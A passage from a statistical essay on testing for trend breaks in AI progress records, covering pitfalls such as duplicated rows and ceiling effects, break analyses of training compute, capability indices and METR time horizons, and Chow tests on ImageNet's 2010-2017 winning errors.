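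In this example, the error can drop by at most 0.1 from one year to the next, so a result that follows a very good one must be good too. This makes successive errors positively correlated, and even a mild correlation raises the false-alarm rate.

### More attempts make a better record

Even if the typical method never improves and all attempts are independent draws from one normal distribution, the best score rises with the number of attempts. The table below uses the standard deviation between attempts as its unit.

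| Attempts so far | Expected best, above the mean | Standard deviation of the best | Expected number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.43 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.35 | 7.5 |

Suppose the typical method improves by 0.1 a year and results vary between teams with a standard deviation of 0.2. If ten teams compete every year, each year's best result stays about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical one, so it improves at the same rate. But if the number of teams grows from 10 to 100 a year over five years, that gap widens by about one standard deviation. This adds almost 0.04 a year to the record's slope, making it nearly 40% steeper, although the typical method improves no faster. A sudden jump in the number of teams would cause a level shift instead.

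The best result in a contest tends to improve as more teams enter, so the growth of the ImageNet contest favors finding a speed-up after 2012. The contest had 24 teams in 2013 and an average of seven in the three previous years. The expected best of 24 independent draws is about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the expected best of seven. That difference probably overstates the effect, since teams that copy one another's methods amount to fewer independent draws.

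The best result also becomes less variable as attempts multiply, so the errors don't have constant variance either.

### The dates depend on the results

New records become rarer as the old best gets harder to beat. If the typical method never improves, the tenth attempt has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. The first ten attempts therefore produce about 2.9 records on average, and the next ninety add only about 2.3.

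A new benchmark can begin with a quick run of improvements that reflects little progress in the field. This makes the early slope too steep and can hide a later speed-up. Benchmarks that began in 2009 or 2010 are especially prone to this problem, because all their pre-2012 results may belong to this early phase. The effect is smaller when methods improve quickly relative to the differences between teams.

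A complete stop in progress may not show up in a list of records. If nobody beats the 2015 record for five years, the list ends in 2015, and a regression on the listed results finds no slowdown. An analyst can include the empty years by using the best score at the end of every year, but then each year without a new record repeats the previous year's score.

### Repeated scores are not new data

Some analysts carry the best score forward to every month or day, or draw a line between results and read off a value for each day. Both methods create many more rows without adding any measurements.

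The invented twelve-point record has a Chow statistic, F, of 4.34 for 2012, just short of significance. If each result appears twelve times, the squared errors around one line and around two lines are both twelve times as large, so their ratio stays the same. But the degrees of freedom rise from 8 to 140, which raises F to 76. With 365 copies of each result, F is about 2,370. Carrying scores forward or interpolating changes the fitted lines a little but inflates F in much the same way.

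BIC has the same problem. For the bend in 2011, the improvement in fit was 8.8 and the penalty for two extra parameters was 5.0. Entering each result twelve times raises the improvement to 106 but the penalty only to 9.9.

Trimming also stops working as a safeguard, because 15 percent of 4,000 daily rows is 600 rows, which could easily contain only one or two actual results. The simplest solution is to run the test on the original results. An analyst who needs a regular series can instead simulate results at the original dates, interpolate each simulated record in the same way as the real one, and take the critical value from the simulated records.

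### Ceilings can imitate a slowdown

Wrong labels in a test set can mislead a break test by making steady progress appear to slow down on the log scale. Suppose the avoidable error starts at 40% and halves every three years for twelve annual results, while wrong labels add a constant 3 percentage points. On the log scale, the avoidable error falls by 0.231 a year throughout, but the measured error falls by 0.203 a year over the first six results and by 0.150 a year over the last six.

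With a σ of 0.1, similar to the invented record's, a t test would report this nonexistent slowdown more than a quarter of the time. On a benchmark that did speed up in 2012, the same flattening would offset part of the speed-up, or add a second apparent break a few years later. The F statistic doesn't show whether a trend sped up or slowed down, so anyone who finds a break should check the sign of the slope change.

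Subtracting the floor before taking logs works only if the analyst knows the floor accurately. In this example, subtracting 4 points instead of 3 turns the false slowdown into a false speed-up from 0.242 a year to 0.285. It is safer to leave out results close to the ceiling, using a cutoff chosen before the test.

### Two meanings of an unbroken trend

The tests so far have mostly assumed that a record without a break scatters around a fixed line. But a record can also grow at a constant average rate without returning to any line:

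Scatter around a line: y(t) = a + bt + error(t)

Random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t − 1) + b + shock(t)

The drift b is the average progress per year in both models. In the first, a lucky result has no effect on later ones, while in the second, the random walk, it raises every later result by the same amount. Benchmark records probably contain both kinds of luck. The advantage from a lucky training run should fade, but the random walk is more realistic when a team wins with a technique that everyone then adopts.

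Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the random walk to forecast the logarithm of the unit costs of 53 improving technologies, from transistors to beer. They report that it forecasts more accurately on average than a fitted line, especially over short horizons. These series record costs rather than benchmark scores, but they also measure technical progress and are often only 15 or 20 points long.

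The random walk gives much wider forecasts. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. If we estimate the drift from m past yearly changes, the forecast error τ years ahead has variance

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate, and the second from the uncertain drift. For the first six results of the invented record, the two models give these 95% prediction intervals:

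| Year | Actual value | Scatter around a line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.2 | 0.69 to 1.43 | 0.53 to 1.67 |
| 2017 | 2.1 | 0.88 to 2.12 | −0.29 to 3.49 |

The 2017 result is almost at the upper limit for the line but unremarkable for the random walk. (The lower limit of −0.29 would be an error rate above 100%, so the interval is only a rough guide. It is also wider than it would be for a real record, because the two dips in the early results inflate the estimate of K.)

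### A break in a random walk

The simplest way to look for a break in a random walk is to study the changes from one result to the next. Without a break, each yearly change is the drift plus an independent shock. A level shift makes one change unusually large. A slope change alters the average of all the later changes. Harris, Harvey and colleagues (2007) use this to estimate the break date in *Testing for a Unit Root in the Presence of a Possible Break*.

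More results hardly help to detect a level shift, because only one change between consecutive results contains it. Later results improve the estimates of the normal drift and the size of the normal shocks, but they can't show whether that change was a break or a large shock. With 12 annual results and a known date, a jump must be about 3.3K to reach 80% power, and with 100 results it must still be about 2.8K. If the results instead scatter independently around a line, the threshold falls from 3.7σ with 12 results to 1.1σ with 100.

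Kejriwal and Perron, in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, reach the same conclusion for long series. If the series follows a random walk, the level component of their test statistic depends on a single shock, however long the series is. They add that more data will not reliably reveal the number of level shifts if the shifts have a fixed size.

The time since the last result matters too. Over a gap of g years, the shocks add up to a variance of K²g, so to compare changes we have to subtract the expected drift from each one and then divide by √g. Suppose K is 0.2 and a new result is 0.5 higher than the drift would predict. This is a jump of about six standard deviations after a two-month gap, but only 1.8 after a two-year gap, which is not significant.

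For a slope change, we compare the average yearly progress on the two sides. Within each side, the changes add up to the last value minus the first, so the results in between don't affect the estimate. If the two sides last L₁ and L₂ years and the record may also jump between them, the standard error of the slope change is

K√(1/L₁ + 1/L₂)

This formula does not include the number of results. Twenty results between 2012 and 2017 therefore give no better estimate of the later slope than one result at each end, though they help to estimate K.

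Uneven dates therefore do less harm than they do under independent scatter around a line. For the two sets of dates compared in the Chow test section, the standard error rises from 0.63K with the even dates to 0.79K with the uneven ones, whereas it more than doubled under independent scatter.

For the invented record, the estimated slope change in 2012 is 0.08 a year with a standard error of 0.11, so t is only 0.7. When we treated the same data as scatter around a line, t was 2.93. The speed-up looks clear only if we assume that shocks don't last.

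A doubling of the rate of progress would be hard to detect in most random-walk records. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. If this held for a benchmark that improved by 0.1 a year before 2012, K would be about 0.096. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would then take 14 to 15 years of results on each side of 2012, from about 1997 to 2027. Farmer and Lafond's relationship is based on cost data, so these figures only indicate the rough scale for benchmarks.

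### Tests that allow for either kind of trend

An analyst who knew which model was right could choose the matching break test. A unit root test, whose null hypothesis is a random walk, is meant to identify the right model. But *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output* (Kejriwal and Lopez, 2010) describes a circular problem. An ignored break makes a series look like a random walk, so the unit root test has to account for breaks. Testing for breaks, in turn, requires knowing whether the series is a random walk.

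This is a problem even with more than a century of data. *Trends in Temperature Data* (2023) applied a standard unit root test to average temperatures from 1880 to 2022. With one method of averaging, the test could not reject a random walk for the global and northern-hemisphere series, but with another, it could. The paper attributes the non-rejections to a break in the trend, which the standard test does not allow for.

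The Perron–Yabu and Harvey–Leybourne–Taylor tests mentioned earlier try to avoid this circle. Perron and Yabu's test, from *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* (2009), works as follows:

1. Fit a trend with a break at a candidate date, and estimate the fraction α of each residual that carries over to the next.
2. Correct α upwards for its least-squares bias.
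3. If α is close enough to 1, set it to exactly 1.
4. Subtract α times the previous value from each value of the series, do the same to the trend terms, and compute the Wald statistic.
5. Repeat this for every candidate date and combine the statistics with the exponential formula.

Step 4 leaves the series unchanged when α is 0 and converts it to successive changes when α is 1. The exponential version matters because its critical values are almost the same for both models, so using the larger value reduces power only slightly. In Kejriwal and Perron's extension to several breaks, for example, the 5% critical values for a second slope change are 2.19 and 2.22 at 15% trimming.

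Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009), in *Simple, Robust, and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis*, instead take a weighted average of the best break statistics for the two models. The weights come from a separate test of whether a series stays close to its trend, which they apply to both the original series and its changes. If the original series appears to wander from its trend, the statistic based on changes gets more weight.

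Perron and Chun (2011), in *Comparisons of Robust Tests for Shifts in Trend*, found that the Perron–Yabu test had more power overall. Its false-alarm rate was also closer to the nominal level than the other test's, except when the noise had a moving-average component, in which part of each shock carries into the next period's noise. That exception could matter for benchmarks, because a random walk with short-lived luck added has such a component. So it isn't obvious which test is better for a benchmark record, even a long one.

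In Kejriwal and Lopez's simulations of random walks with 150 and 200 points, a robust test for either a jump or a slope change often rejected when there was only a jump. Tests aimed at the slope were more accurate, which is another reason to test the slope alone while allowing for a jump.

### Why fifteen results can't settle it

The models differ in the correlation they imply between successive changes. If results scatter independently around a line, a lucky result makes one change too large and the next too small, so the correlation is −0.5. In a random walk, the correlation is zero. If a fraction ρ of each error carries over to the next year, the correlation is −(1 − ρ)/2, which is −0.25 for ρ = 0.5 and −0.15 for ρ = 0.7.

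Fifteen annual results contain fourteen changes, and a correlation estimated from fourteen changes has a standard error of about 0.27. Even the two extreme cases are less than two standard errors apart, and a ρ of 0.7 is almost impossible to tell from a random walk. The invented record has a correlation of −0.60, which favors scatter around a line, but much of that correlation comes from the two dips that a real record could not contain.

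Farmer and Lafond's results show how unreliable estimates from short series are. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a more general model with a parameter θ, which is 0 for a random walk and −1 for independent scatter around a line. Positive values mean that good years tend to follow good years. The costs of two chemicals, phenol and acrylonitrile, both fell by about 8% a year in series of 14 points, but the estimated θ was at opposite ends of its range, −1 for phenol and +1 for acrylonitrile. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series much too short for unit root tests, so they pooled thousands of forecasts across technologies.

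Even with 100 points, it would be hard to tell a random walk from a series that returns to a trend with a break. *Unit Root Testing with Slowly Varying Trends* (2020) reports simulations in which the trend had a sharp break and each shock faded by 10% per period. With 100 points, the standard unit root test correctly rejected a random walk at most 17% of the time, and one alternative test did so at most 32% of the time.

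The robust break tests can't make up for the missing information. The Perron–Yabu test treats estimates of α close enough to 1 as exactly 1, and the margin shrinks as the series grows. If the margin is 1/√n, for example, the cutoff for α is 0.90 with 100 points but only 0.74 with 15. Since estimates of α vary widely in short records, a small change in one result could switch the test from one model to the other. A real bend that the fitted trend leaves out makes this worse, because it makes the residuals look persistent. Doornik warns that an unmodelled second break can shift the Harvey–Leybourne–Taylor weights entirely to the test on changes.

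With fifteen results, it makes more sense to run the simulation from the previous section under both models, scatter around a line and a random walk. For the random walk, the analyst replaces the independent errors with a running total of random shocks, each with a variance proportional to the time since the previous result. If the break is significant under both models, the choice between them doesn't matter. If it is significant only for scatter around a line, the case for a break depends on evidence from outside the record, such as whether later teams built on the winning system or started from scratch.

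## Break analyses of longer AI series: training compute, capability indices and time horizons

Researchers usually can't detect a doubling in the rate of progress from a short record of one noisy benchmark. Some other AI series contain larger changes or less noise, and researchers have already looked for breaks in several of them. Their results show how large a change must be before researchers can detect it, date it, and tell whether the trend bent at one date or curved gradually.

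### Training compute and the start of deep learning

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated it for about 15 systems and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A 2019 addendum to their analysis added ten older systems and put the doubling time before 2012 at about two years.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They fitted separate lines to the logarithm of compute before and after deep learning began, and tried two starting dates for it. The counts below exclude a few systems that used unusually little compute, and brackets show 95% intervals.

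| Start of deep learning | Systems before / after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19 / 98 | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3) | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) |
| 2012 | 26 / 91 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0) | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) |

Sevilla and colleagues did not run a break test, but they hardly needed one. Judging by the published intervals, the two slopes differ by roughly eight to eleven standard errors, and a difference of about three would give a test 80% power to detect a break at a known date.

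The estimates barely change between the two rows because only seven systems date from 2010 or 2011, so only those seven move from one period to the other. That makes the finding of a speed-up robust, but the series provides almost no evidence on whether deep learning began in 2010 or 2012.

In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues argue for 2010 from the history of the field. Researchers were training neural networks on graphics chips by 2006. By 2010 some networks had up to nine hidden layers, against AlexNet's eight, and neural networks had clearly beaten earlier results on handwritten digits and on a language task. Speech researchers held a workshop on deep learning in 2009, and most of their field had accepted it by early 2012, months before AlexNet won. Hansen asks for this kind of outside evidence, although Sevilla and colleagues had also seen their own chart, in which the trend changes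 around 2010. If the methods arrived over several years, even a perfect test might not pick 2012.

The closest thing here to a state-of-the-art record is the subset of systems that used more compute than any before them. It has ten systems up to 2009 and seven from then until 2016, about as many as a benchmark record. The doubling time falls from 19.9 months (14.4 to 30.4) to 7.2 months (3.1 to 11.9), and the intervals don't overlap. So a short record can reveal a change of this size, but this one had about half a century of earlier results to establish the old slope. A benchmark that began in 2009 has three years. (Sevilla and colleagues also caution against regressions on record-setters, because outliers tend to dominate them.)

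The pattern after 2015 is less clear, even with data on dozens of systems. Sevilla and colleagues think a separate group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo, broke away from a main trend that continued unchanged. They first picked the group's members by eye and then set a numerical threshold to match. But one could also describe the same data as a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

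The estimated doubling time also depends on the period chosen. Across 31 systems in the newer dataset, from roughly the period that Amodei and Hernandez studied, training compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to their estimate of 3.4. Over the whole decade from 2012, the newer dataset gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. The research institute Epoch AI concluded in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) that forecasts based on the older estimate had been biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two.

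In 2024 Epoch AI tripled the number of compute estimates and compared steady exponential growth since 2010 with a bend, a jump and a hyperbolic curve. For notable models as a whole, none of the alternatives reliably beat steady growth of about 4.1 times a year, but Epoch could not rule out an acceleration. When it resampled the data, the date of the best-fitting acceleration ranged from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the series.

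Growth in training compute clearly slowed among models that were in the top ten for compute when they appeared. When two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were excluded, a trend with a bend fit better than an unbroken trend by 21 points of BIC, which at face value is a Bayes factor of about 35,000. The interval for the date of the bend still ran from October 2016 to August 2019. A bend also had a slightly better BIC than a jump, but including the outliers reversed that ranking.

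More recent Epoch pages still summarise the period with single growth rates of 4.4 times a year since 2010 for AI models generally and 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models. The 2024 update raises the possibility that the change around 2010 is part of a much longer, smooth acceleration.

### A faster pace from 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, building on the S-curve method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI looked for a break in the index using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new high. Epoch fitted two lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and kept the date that gave the smallest squared error.

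The best-fitting date for the bend was April 8, 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, a speed-up that Epoch rounds to 90%. With the date counted as a parameter, BIC favoured the bend by about 3.5 points, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7.

Epoch did not report a p-value, but its published scores imply an F statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. If the break date had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be about 0.007. Allowing for the search for that date raises it to around 0.04, using a bound that assumes evenly spaced dates and independent errors. This series alone therefore provides decent but not overwhelming evidence of a speed-up.

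It is still much better than a single benchmark would usually provide, because the noise is low. The frontier models scatter around the two lines by about 3 points, which equals less than five months of progress at the old rate. On the noisy benchmark considered earlier, the scatter equaled almost two years of progress.

Epoch also resampled the frontier points with replacement 2,000 times, and the model with a bend had the better BIC in about 80% of the resamples. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but not how often a steady trend would look this bent by chance.

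Ho and colleagues had run their own detection method on historical data and also found a break in April 2024. The speed-up was 1.95 times, just short of the factor of 2 they required to count it. The two analyses share much of their data, so their agreement on the date is not independent confirmation.

Epoch's 90% interval for the break date runs from March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024. The lower end is three days after the release of GPT-4. No model beat GPT-4's score until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so for almost a year there are no frontier results to show which of the two lines progress was following. The early slope is also poorly supported because most frontier results before GPT-4 come from a few months around the start of 2022.

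But a wide interval is normal for a bend of this strength, even with ideal dates. Let z be the slope change divided by its standard error, and L the length of the record. For a bend in the middle of a long series of evenly spaced results,

standard error of the date ≈ 0.29 × L / z

When z is 2.8, which gives 80% power to detect a break at a known date, the 95% interval for the date extends a fifth of the record's length in each direction. For the capabilities index, z is about 3.2 and L is about four years, so the formula gives a 90% interval 14 months wide, compared with 17 months for Epoch's interval.

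On a twelve-year benchmark record, a bend that is only just detectable could be dated to within about 2.4 years either way. If it happened in 2012, both 2010 and 2014 would remain possible dates. Narrowing the interval to one year either way would require a slope change of nearly seven standard errors, well over twice the size needed to detect a bend.

### Eight curves on four metrics

Epoch's 2025 analysis compared a bend only with a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It applied them to four metrics: the capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, and the time horizons published by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success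 rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

Epoch judged each curve by its predictions rather than by its fit to past data. It fitted the curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this.

Progress sped up on three of the four metrics. The best predictor for those three was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

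On the fourth metric, WeirdML V2, the straight line fit best. Epoch suggests that AI companies had not been training models for the benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. It adds that the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a test would have limited power to detect a break. Both explanations predict that the test will find no break, so the result cannot be used to choose between them. Much the same problem arises when a test finds no break in a benchmark that began in 2010 or 2011.

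Epoch prepared each series in four ways to see whether the conclusions held:

- models that beat every earlier score;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- the best score so far, repeated for every day;
- daily values interpolated between one record and the next.

The general conclusions were the same each time. The two daily versions are meant to stop a burst of releases from counting for more than a quiet period. But they add rows without adding measurements, so they are poorly suited to fitting the one candidate curve that uses BIC to choose a break.

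To rank the curves, Epoch repeatedly left out one observation, or a block of daily values, and checked which curve came first. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the "best-performing" set. Epoch rightly calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test. The 5% is not a significance level, because the procedure doesn't measure how often a steady trend would lose. Counting the trials also overstates how much independent evidence they provide. For instance, all the predictions for the capabilities index concern models released after June 2024, so its ranking mostly shows which curve would have best forecast that one period.

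### The date and shape of the change in METR's data

METR's researchers had themselves noticed in 2025 that the time horizon seemed to be doubling every four months rather than every seven. In an informal reanalysis of the record-setting models, a two-piece line beat a single line on BIC. The analyst then removed 20% of the points at random, thousands of times, and found the best date for the bend each time:

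| Percentile of the estimates | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the bend | 2023.00 | 2024.14 | 2024.31 | 2024.35 | 2024.36 |

Half the estimates fall within about eleven weeks in early 2024, but this range is not a confidence interval. Each trial keeps four fifths of the data, so the results resemble one another, and for something like an average they spread only half as widely as the real uncertainty. Epoch AI also fitted a bend to METR's data and put it in October 2024, later than at least 95% of these estimates.

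Those six months matter because OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. If the trend bent in April, something other than reasoning models must have started it, perhaps earlier changes in how companies trained their models. A bend in October would be consistent with reasoning models as the cause. The same difficulty arises in the 2012 debate. If the date of a break is uncertain by a year or two, we cannot tell whether it came from AlexNet or from the earlier work on speech and handwriting.

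The trend may not have bent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results up to GPT-5.2, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The analyst let ability follow a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, and their scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about six points, but their forecasts differed much more. The straight line reached a time horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, the quadratic reached it at the end of 2029, and the S-curve almost never reached it.

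A commenter from METR replied that the main analysis had left out the oldest models. METR has results back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the commenter expected only a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full range well. The analyst refitted everything and found an even smaller gap between the four curves, about three points at most, but the older models added a visible kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well. The analyst did not try a two-piece line because the models took so long to run, so the exchange lacks the most interesting comparison, between a bend and a smooth curve on the full data.

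A statistician who works with METR questioned the measurements, because METR had human completion times for only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks and the rest were estimates. If those estimates were too high, they would inflate the time horizons of the newest models, which are the ones that can do long tasks, and a steady trend would appear to bend upwards.

METR's data are also consistent with a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the time horizons, with one inflection point just after o1-preview and another that was in the near future when the paper appeared. This model matches the existing points more closely than METR's exponential and predicts a plateau. But it also has more parameters, so its closer fit to existing points is weak evidence for a plateau, and the authors concede that the comparison is not rigorous.

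### Why the shape is so hard to see

A significant break test is evidence against a constant rate of progress, but it doesn't show whether the rate changed suddenly or gradually. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that the usual sup-F test also rejects a constant rate when the true trend is a smooth, accelerating curve, with a probability that approaches one as the series gets longer. This happens because two lines fit a curve better than one does.

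Identifying a bend is harder than rejecting a straight line, because a smooth curve can closely match a bend. For a bend in the middle of a long, evenly spaced record, a fitted quadratic captures 15/16 of the squared distance between the bent trend and the best straight line. Only the remaining 1/16 distinguishes the bend from the curve, so allowing for a quadratic makes the standard error of the slope change four times as large.

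| Goal | Slope change needed, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Detect a change of pace with 80% power | 2.8 |
| Date the bend to within a tenth of the record's length (95% interval) | 5.7 |
| Tell the bend from a quadratic with 80% power | 11.2 |

(All three figures assume independent errors with a known σ. The first and third also treat the date as known, so a real analysis would need more. Bends nearer the end of a record are harder to detect at all, but a quadratic imitates them less well.)

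So as results accumulate, an analyst can normally tell that the pace has changed long before they can tell when it changed, and it takes longer still to tell whether it changed suddenly. Over a fixed time span, telling a bend from a quadratic takes sixteen times as many results as telling it from a straight line. The speed-up in the capabilities index, at about 3.2 standard errors, is only large enough to show that the pace changed. The change in training compute around 2010 is almost large enough to show whether it was sudden, but the early results are so sparse that figures that assume even spacing are only a loose guide, and Sevilla and colleagues did not fit a smooth curve for comparison.

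### A larger break in late 2025

The most recent of these analyses found the sharpest change. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight tasks from AI research to test how well AI models design and interpret experiments. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the computing time a model needs to reach a given score with the time the best human expert needs. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computing time as the expert.

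They fitted the logarithm of the multiplier to release dates for 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, and computed the Chow F at every release that left at least three models on each side. The largest value was 26.5, at OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. They used the residuals around a single line to simulate 3,000 series with no break, rather than relying on a published table, and got a p-value below 0.001. The doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0, so progress was more than four times as fast.

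Seventeen points can be enough to detect a break if the change is this large. The result also held up well when Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled the tasks and runs and varied their method in several ways. In every variation but one, at least 91% of the resamples had an F above the 5% critical value. The share was 82% in the variation that left out the two newest models.

The choice of critical value also decides the result for a second measure from the same experiments, the performance multiplier, which ignores computing time and compares only final scores. Its largest F was 7.2, also in December 2025, with a simulated p-value of 0.12. The equivalent Wald statistic is 14.4, which exceeds Kurozumi's long-series critical value of 12.80, so an analyst using that table would have reported a break in this series too. Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months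 throughout.

Whether progress sped up can depend on the measure. From late 2025, the models' efficiency improved much faster, but the quality of the same models' final results on the same tasks showed no significant change of pace. With only 17 points, though, the test may have missed a moderate speed-up in final scores.

Even the strong break has an uncertain date. The search placed it at December 11, 2025 in only 48% of the resamples, and at the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. This makes the doubling time after the break less certain too. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 4.8 months with the date held fixed, but 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date is estimated separately in each resample.

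The simulated critical values also assume independent residuals, but successive models from one company often build on each other, so their residuals may be correlated. An F of 26.5 is far enough above the critical values to allow for a good deal of correlation, but 17 points are too few to test for it.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried one continuous line with a bend, which slightly shortened the typical estimate of the later doubling time, to 2.5 months. The single straight line ran too low at both ends of the period and too high in the middle, a pattern that either a sudden bend or a steady acceleration would produce. They did not report a comparison with a smooth curve.

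## Testing benchmark records that span 2012

The ImageNet contest made 2012 famous, so its record is the natural one to test first. The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's up to five labels was right. Each year's winner beat the previous year's, so the eight winning scores form a state-of-the-art record for the contest.

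### ImageNet's eight winners

| Year | Winning error | −ln(error) | Fall in error since last year | Contest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 1.266 | – | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 1.355 | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 1.808 | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 2.146 | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 2.703 | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.333 | 47% | 157 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 3.510 | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 3.794 | 25% | 115 |

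The first five errors come from Russakovsky and colleagues. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) report the 2015 figure for their own winning entry. ImageNet's results page for 2016 lists 2.991%, and *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) gives 2.251% for the last winner. In *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the organisers Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) show the same series rounded and count the entries.

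Only two results precede 2012, one too few for the usual predictive Chow test. The roles can be reversed: fit a line to the six results from 2012 onwards, and see how badly the two earlier results spoil the fit. On the log scale:

1. A single line through all eight results rises by 0.400 a year and has a squared error S of 0.1454.
2. A line through the last six rises by 0.419 a year and has a squared error S₁ of 0.0897.
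3. F = [(0.1454 − 0.0897) / 2] / [0.0897 / 4] = 0.0278 / 0.0224 = 1.24

The 5% critical value with 2 and 4 degrees of freedom is 6.94, and the p-value is 0.38. In percentage points, S is 62.6 and S₁ is 17.6, which gives an F of 5.1 and a p-value of 0.08. The logit scale gives an F of 0.9. The 2012 jump is not significant at the 5% level on any of the three scales.

### Why the scale matters so much

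Extending the later line back to 2010 and 2011 shows where the difference comes from. The actual errors were 28% and 26%. In percentage points, the line predicts 20.1% and 17.3%, about eight points too low in both years. On the log scale, it predicts 37% for 2010, which is too high, and 24% for 2011, which is slightly too low.

The percentage-point line fits poorly because the error flattened out as it approached zero. An error that fell by exactly a third every year from 2010 to 2017 would flatten out in the same way, and would give an F of about 22 in percentage points. So even a significant F in percentage points would not have been evidence that anything changed in 2012.

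The scale also affects how unusual 2012 looks. AlexNet's improvement of 9.4 percentage points is almost twice the next largest, 5.0 points in 2014. But the 2014 and 2015 winners each cut the remaining error by a larger fraction than AlexNet did.

### Why the jump is not significant

The main problem is that two results give very little information about the old trend. From 2010 to 2011, −ln(error) rose by 0.09, so progress after 2012 was almost five times as fast. The estimated slope change is 0.33 a year, but its 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.93. The test would have 80% power only if the change were about 0.80 a year, which means errors falling by almost 60% every year after 2012.

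AI Impacts' estimate that AlexNet was four years ahead of the log trend depends on the same single step. If the 2011 winner had scored 24% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been just over one year ahead.

The scatter around the later line is also fairly large, with a σ of about 0.15. Very little of it comes from the limited number of test images. Russakovsky and colleagues put AlexNet's error between 16.0% and 16.8% with 99.9% confidence, which is a standard error of about 0.007 on the log scale. The rest comes from the field's uneven progress, and a larger test set would not reduce it.

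(Treating the record as a random walk makes little difference here. The slope change then has a t of 1.5, the same as for scatter around a line.)

A placebo test gives another view of the same record. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) used one on a different kind of data, in a study of how the public responds to AI innovations. It looked for breaks at four milestones of 2022, including the releases of DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT, and compared them with the eight months that had no milestone. The strongest break was in February, an ordinary month, and ChatGPT's month came 11th out of 12. For ImageNet on the log scale, the F statistics for every year that leaves two results on each side are:

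| Break year | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

2012 comes third out of five. Someone who had never heard of AlexNet would not pick that year from the winning scores.

### Adding the runner-up

The 2012 runner-up, a team from Tokyo, used the older approach of hand-designed image features with a simple classifier. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had used methods of the same general kind. These three entries had errors of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012.

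On the log scale, a line through these three results rises by 0.04 a year, compared with 0.42 for the six neural winners. The difference is 0.38 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.64 and a p-value of about 0.013. Adding the extra result more than halves the standard error, because the old trend then covers two years instead of one.

This calculation compares two methods, so it is no longer a break test on the record. It assumes equal noise in both groups, which is doubtful because the three old results lie much closer to their line. We also thought of the comparison only because we already knew how the 2012 contest ended. After 2012 almost every team switched to neural networks, so we can't tell whether the old methods had stalled.

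### How many earlier results would be enough?

Suppose the contest had started earlier, with one winner a year, the same σ of 0.15 and the same six results from 2012 onwards. The last column assumes that the error had been falling by 8.5% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2011.

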